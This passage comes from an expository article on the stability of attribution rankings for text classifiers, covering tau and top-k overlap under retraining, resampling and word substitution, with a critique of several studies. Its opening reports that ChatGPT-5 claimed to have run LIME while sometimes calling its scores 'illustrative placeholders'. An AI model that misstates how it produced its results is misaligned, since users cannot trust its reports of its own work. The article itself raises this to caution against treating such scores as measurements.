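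The researchers also asked the models how they had computed their scores. ChatGPT-5 usually replied that it had run LIME, but in several cases it said the values were "illustrative placeholders". These replies are also self-explanations, so they are weak evidence of what the model did, and they give no reason to treat the scores as measurements.

Teofili and colleagues use agreement to choose which features to test, without treating it as proof of correctness. Their hybrid method, ELLMER, collects the highest-scoring features from all three prompts, keeps those that occur most often, and passes only these to a method such as CERTA, which tests them by changing the input. The CERTA-based version was almost as faithful as CERTA itself, with an average difference of .01, and the hybrid approach reduced the cost by up to a factor of ten.

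## Stability under retraining, resampling and rewording

Tau and top-k intersection can also compare rankings from a single attribution method before and after retraining the model, rerunning the method or rewording the input. A low score means something different in each case, and each case needs its own baseline.

| Change | Held fixed | What a low score can mean | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | text, training data, method, predicted class | the models rely on different words, or the method magnifies small differences | an untrained model, and a second run on the same model if the method samples |
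| Resampling | text, model, method | the method drew too few samples to separate the scores | a run with many more samples |
| Rewording | model, method, predicted class | the model treats the new wording differently, or the method is unstable | a second run on the unedited text, and random edits of the same kind |

### Retraining

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained each text classifier with ten random seeds on seven datasets. They compared the top 20% most important words by Jaccard distance (1 − *J*). On average, 40–60% of these words differed from one seed to another. The patterns were similar for attention, gradients and LIME, although the LIME results also include LIME's own sampling noise.

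If the 40–60% is a Jaccard distance, the top-k intersection for a typical text is between .57 and .75. This is far above the chance level of .20, but retraining would still change one or two words in a five-word explanation.

Madhyastha and Jain argue that the reasons for a decision should be roughly the same whatever the random seed. But two equally accurate models may rely on different words, and a faithful method should then rank the words differently. Madhyastha and Jain change the training rather than the attribution method. They keep a running average of the network's weights and put it back into the network after each pass through the data. In one comparison, this cut the divergence between the seeds' attention weights by about 60%, mostly with little effect on accuracy. The models became more alike, but this doesn't show that their explanations became more faithful.

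In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained two copies of each classifier from different starting weights and compared their top 25% of tokens, using only texts for which both copies predicted the same class. As a baseline, they also compared the first copy with an untrained model. The table gives the average Jaccard index over four datasets and four language models. SmoothGrad is a gradient method that averages over noisy copies of the input.

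| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained | Cases within .10 of each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | .68 | .69 | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | .67 | .64 | 12 of 16 |
| Integrated gradients | .56 | .50 | 7 of 16 |
| KernelSHAP | .65 | .29 | 0 of 16 |

For the plain gradient, the Jaccard index between two trained models is .68, far above the value of about .14 expected from two random sets of tokens. But the index is just as high between a trained model and an untrained one, so it is almost no evidence of what the two trained models have learned. The .65 for KernelSHAP is more informative because training accounts for more than half of it.

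The untrained model is only partly random, however. Zafar and colleagues kept the first model's encoder, the pretrained part of the network that turns tokens into internal representations, and randomised only the layers on top of it. Gradients pass through this shared encoder, which alone may make them similar in the two models. KernelSHAP uses only the model's outputs, which may explain why it passes the test more easily.

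### Context, class and task

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 language models per task, kept those with equivalent accuracy, and explained only texts that all of them classified the same way. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer and always gives the same scores for the same model and text.

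Their measure is the mean correlation with the mean explanation. For each model, they compute the Pearson correlation between its word scores and the word scores averaged over all the other models, then take the mean of these correlations over all models.

These values are higher than an average over pairs of models would be, because averaging removes much of the noise from one side of the comparison. If every pair of *m* models has the same correlation *r* and the scores have equal variance, the measure is

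$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1+(m-2)\,r}{m-1}}}\;\approx\;\sqrt r \quad\text{for large } m$$

A value of .70 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about .49 between two individual models. That is a tau of only about .33, by the rough conversion given earlier for normally distributed scores.

Loncour and colleagues tested three influences on stability.

- **Context.** In an artificial task, ten-word sentences belonged to one class if they contained "John" and to the other if they contained "James". The explanations were almost perfectly stable and gave a high score only to the name. Shuffling the words of every sentence lowered stability slightly but significantly.
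- **Class.** When a random word replaced "James", only the absence of "John" marked the second class. Stability for that class fell to around .7.
- **Task.** The largest difference was between two real tasks. Explanations were more stable when the models told astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts (99.8% accuracy) than when they told French news articles from opinion pieces (about 96%).

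The researchers suggest that the two kinds of abstract have more distinctive vocabulary than the press articles. But the press articles are also more than twice as long and are in French, which required a different language model, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

In the class without "John", no word should score high, because LRP can only score words that are present. The models' scores still correlate at around .7, whereas random scores would correlate at about 0. The average scores were highest at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word, so position seems to affect the scores similarly across models. Ranking the words by position alone would therefore be a stricter baseline than random scores.

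Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, used the same measure to test whether the top of the ranking is more stable than the rest. They trained 100 equivalent models to separate French news from opinion, explained ten excerpts with LRP, and set all but the *k* highest scores to zero. Similarity was lowest for *k* = 1 and levelled off at .4 to .5 from about 20 words for opinion excerpts, and at .6 to .8 from about 60 words for news. Since the excerpts have only 69 to 129 tokens, a short list of top words shows less of what the models share than a long one does.

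Bogaert and colleagues also asked 42 people to classify the excerpts and highlight the words that had led to their choice. Agreement fell when only the most important word counted, but much less between people than between models. People were more consistent on opinion texts, while the models were more consistent on news, so human agreement can't be used to predict which class will have the more consistent model explanations.

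### Does low overlap mean that models decide differently?

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (September 2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues use top-k intersection to compare models. When two models of nearly equal accuracy predict the same class for an input but share few top features, they take this as a sign that the models base the decision on different evidence, which they call decision-basis multiplicity.

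The experiments used 100 trained networks for each condition and separately varied the starting weights, the order of the data and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Changing the starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap between the top *k* features, especially on tabular data. The pattern was broadly the same for four attribution methods and for values of *k* from 5% to 25% of the features.

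The study covers only tabular data and images, and its main result may not carry over to text. Differences in starting weights caused the most variation in the study, but most text classifiers start from a pretrained language model, so retraining changes the starting weights of only the last layers.

The average overlap expected by chance is .10 for both images and tables, although Apicella and colleagues also suggest that chance agreement is more likely on images, because the top 10% of a small colour image contains about 307 values and the top 10% of a table row only a handful. Chance overlap varies more when the top 10% contains fewer values, so a high overlap on a single table row is weaker evidence than the same overlap on an image.

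Two models' top words can have low overlap even when the models share the same causal mechanism, because the attribution method may be inaccurate for one or both models, or the top scores may be so close that a trivial difference reorders them. For a more direct test of whether the mechanisms differ, an analyst can delete the first model's top words and run both models again. If the second model's output falls as much as it does when its own top words are deleted, the two models depend on the first model's words about equally, despite the low overlap.

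### Resampling

When a method runs twice on the same text and model, any change in the ranking comes from the method's own sampling. Attention, plain gradients and integrated gradients do no sampling, so they return the same scores each time.

*Beyond Surface Alignment*, a dissertation by Yang (2026), examines how Shapley rankings change with the seed on two datasets, Yelp-Polarity (reviews) and MNLI (inference). Longer inputs had less stable rankings, probably because more words share a limited total effect, which leaves smaller gaps between their scores.

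*Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) uses the same two datasets and treats Spearman's rho as its main measure because the mean squared error of the scores is a poor guide to ranking stability. The repeated SHAP runs described earlier also suggest that this error is a poor guide.

The cost of a stable ranking follows from the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose each run adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every score. If the true scores of two words differ by Δ, a run orders them correctly with probability Φ(Δ/(σ√2)). Two runs agree on the pair if both are right or both are wrong, so the expected tau between two runs is

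$$\mathbb{E}[\tau]=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{ij}}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)-1\right)^2$$

Halving the noise takes four times as many samples. The table applies the formula to the signed scores A of the running example.

| Relative cost | Noise per score (σ) | Expected tau between runs | Runs with the same first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .10 | .69 | 96% |
| 4 | .05 | .85 | over 99.9% |
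| 16 | .025 | .94 | over 99.9% |

Top-1 intersection is almost perfect even with the fewest samples because "brilliant" leads by .30. Most of the extra computation goes into ordering words that hardly matter. "By" and "a" differ by only .01, and ordering them correctly 95% of the time would take about 540 times the original number of samples. Someone who needs only the top word can therefore stop sampling much earlier than someone who reports tau over the whole text. If the leading words have nearly equal scores, however, top-k intersection takes just as much computation to stabilise.

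*Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* avoids repeated sampling by training a network to predict Shapley scores directly. In a deletion test that Yang reports, this network was more faithful than KernelSHAP with 200 samples but less faithful than sampling methods that need more computation. Because the randomness is confined to training, the trained network gives the same scores every time. Its tau between runs is therefore 1, even if the scores are inaccurate.

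Burger and colleagues varied the number of altered copies LIME makes of each text from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one from the default of 5,000. The average similarity was 82% to 84% for two datasets of short texts and 72% for film reviews. Below about 4,000 copies, small changes in the number led to clearly different explanations of film reviews. They settled on 4,500 copies for film reviews, 2,500 for symptom descriptions and 1,500 for the shortest texts.

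### Matching words after an edit

To compare explanations before and after an edit, the analyst has to decide which words correspond. Sinha and colleagues match words by position. Their edits replace single words, so the fourth word of the new text corresponds to the fourth word of the old one, even if it was replaced. This requires both texts to have the same number of words, but a tokenizer may split a replacement into more fragments than the original word. They therefore merge each word's fragments before matching and give the word the fragment score with the largest absolute value, keeping its sign.

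Matching by position fails when an edit adds or removes a word. Suppose someone deletes the "a" at the start of the running example and every other word keeps its score. If the analyst compares the first seven positions of both texts, "dull" is paired with "a", "script" with "dull", and so on. Tau in absolute order is then -.33, although the remaining words are still ranked in the same order. The analyst should align the texts first and compare only the words that have a counterpart.

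Burger and colleagues match words by spelling. This causes trouble with synonyms, as described earlier, and also when a replacement already occurs in the text. In one tweet, they replace "think" with "thinking", which the tweet already contains. "Thinking" moves from fifth to first place, and they present this as a manipulated explanation. But LIME pools repeated words, so the new score covers two words that had separate scores before, and this may account for some of the rise.

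### Rewording

Sinha and colleagues replaced words with near-synonyms that kept the predicted class, and searched for the replacements that maximised the distance between the original and new attribution scores. As a baseline, they chose at random among replacements that met the same conditions. The table gives their results for integrated gradients on film-review sentences, with negative values of Spearman's rho set to 0.

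| Model | Words replaced | Rho, searched | Rho, random | Top-50% intersection, searched | Top-50% intersection, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | up to 10% | .65 | .80 | .77 | .81 |
| DistilBERT | 40–50% | .31 | .47 | .60 | .62 |
| RoBERTa | up to 10% | .64 | .81 | .75 | .81 |
| RoBERTa | 40–50% | .42 | .48 | .63 | .65 |

Integrated gradients has no sampling noise, so a rerun on the unedited text would give a rho of 1. When up to 10% of the words are replaced, random edits lower DistilBERT's rho by .20, and edits chosen by the search lower it by another .15. The top-50% intersection is nearly the same for both kinds of edit, and a value of .60 is close to the .50 expected from unrelated rankings. For LIME on the same sentences, the paper reports identical numbers for rho and top-50% intersection, so at least one of the two tables must be wrong.

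The predicted class stays the same in these experiments, but the model's confidence in it can change. In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "a occasionally exasperating flick", and the model's confidence that the review is negative falls from .98 to .57. The explanation should change when confidence falls that much. Across the sentences, DistilBERT's average confidence fell from .97 to .82 after four replacements, while RoBERTa's stayed at .98. RoBERTa's results are therefore better evidence that explanations can change even when the prediction stays the same.

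Burger and colleagues object that Sinha and colleagues allow edits to the most important words, which in itself changes the explanation. They also object that running LIME with only 500 altered copies exaggerates its instability. Burger and colleagues leave the top words alone, replace about 10% of the words, and use more copies. They also rerun LIME on the unedited text to measure how much its explanation changes without any edits. The table averages their results over three language models and converts their measure of rank change back into rho, again clipped at 0.

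| Texts | *k* | Rho: no edit | Rho: random edits | Rho: searched edits | Top-k: no edit | Top-k: random edits | Top-k: searched edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | .55 | .47 | .30 | .83 | .81 | .73 |
| Symptom descriptions | 3 | .72 | .61 | .41 | .83 | .81 | .71 |
| Gender-bias texts | 2 | .84 | .72 | .52 | .90 | .75 | .73 |

For film reviews, rho is .55 between two runs on the same text and .30 after the edits, so noise accounts for .45 of the drop from 1 and the edits for .25. Similarly, noise accounts for .17 of the .27 loss in top-k intersection. For a method that samples, the analyst therefore has to subtract the loss between two runs on the same text before attributing the rest to the edit.

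Subtraction can still mislead when datasets differ in noise, because noise also lowers the measured value of the agreement that remains. For ordinary correlations, Spearman's correction for attenuation divides the observed correlation by the correlation between reruns. Applying this to the table gives .54 for film reviews, .56 for symptom descriptions and .61 for the gender-bias texts. After correction, the edits seem to affect all three similarly, whereas explanations of film reviews look much more fragile in the raw values. The correction is only approximate here, because Burger and colleagues clip negative values and compute rho from very few words.

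A rerun of LIME on the unedited text is a lenient baseline for edits found by search. At each step, the search explains many candidate texts with LIME and keeps the one whose explanation is least similar to the original. Some explanations differ only because LIME drew an unlucky sample, and the search tends to select these. Picking the worst of 20 reruns on an unedited text would also make LIME look fragile, because the lowest of 20 values from a normal distribution is on average 1.9 standard deviations below the mean. Explaining the final edited text again with fresh samples would remove this bias.
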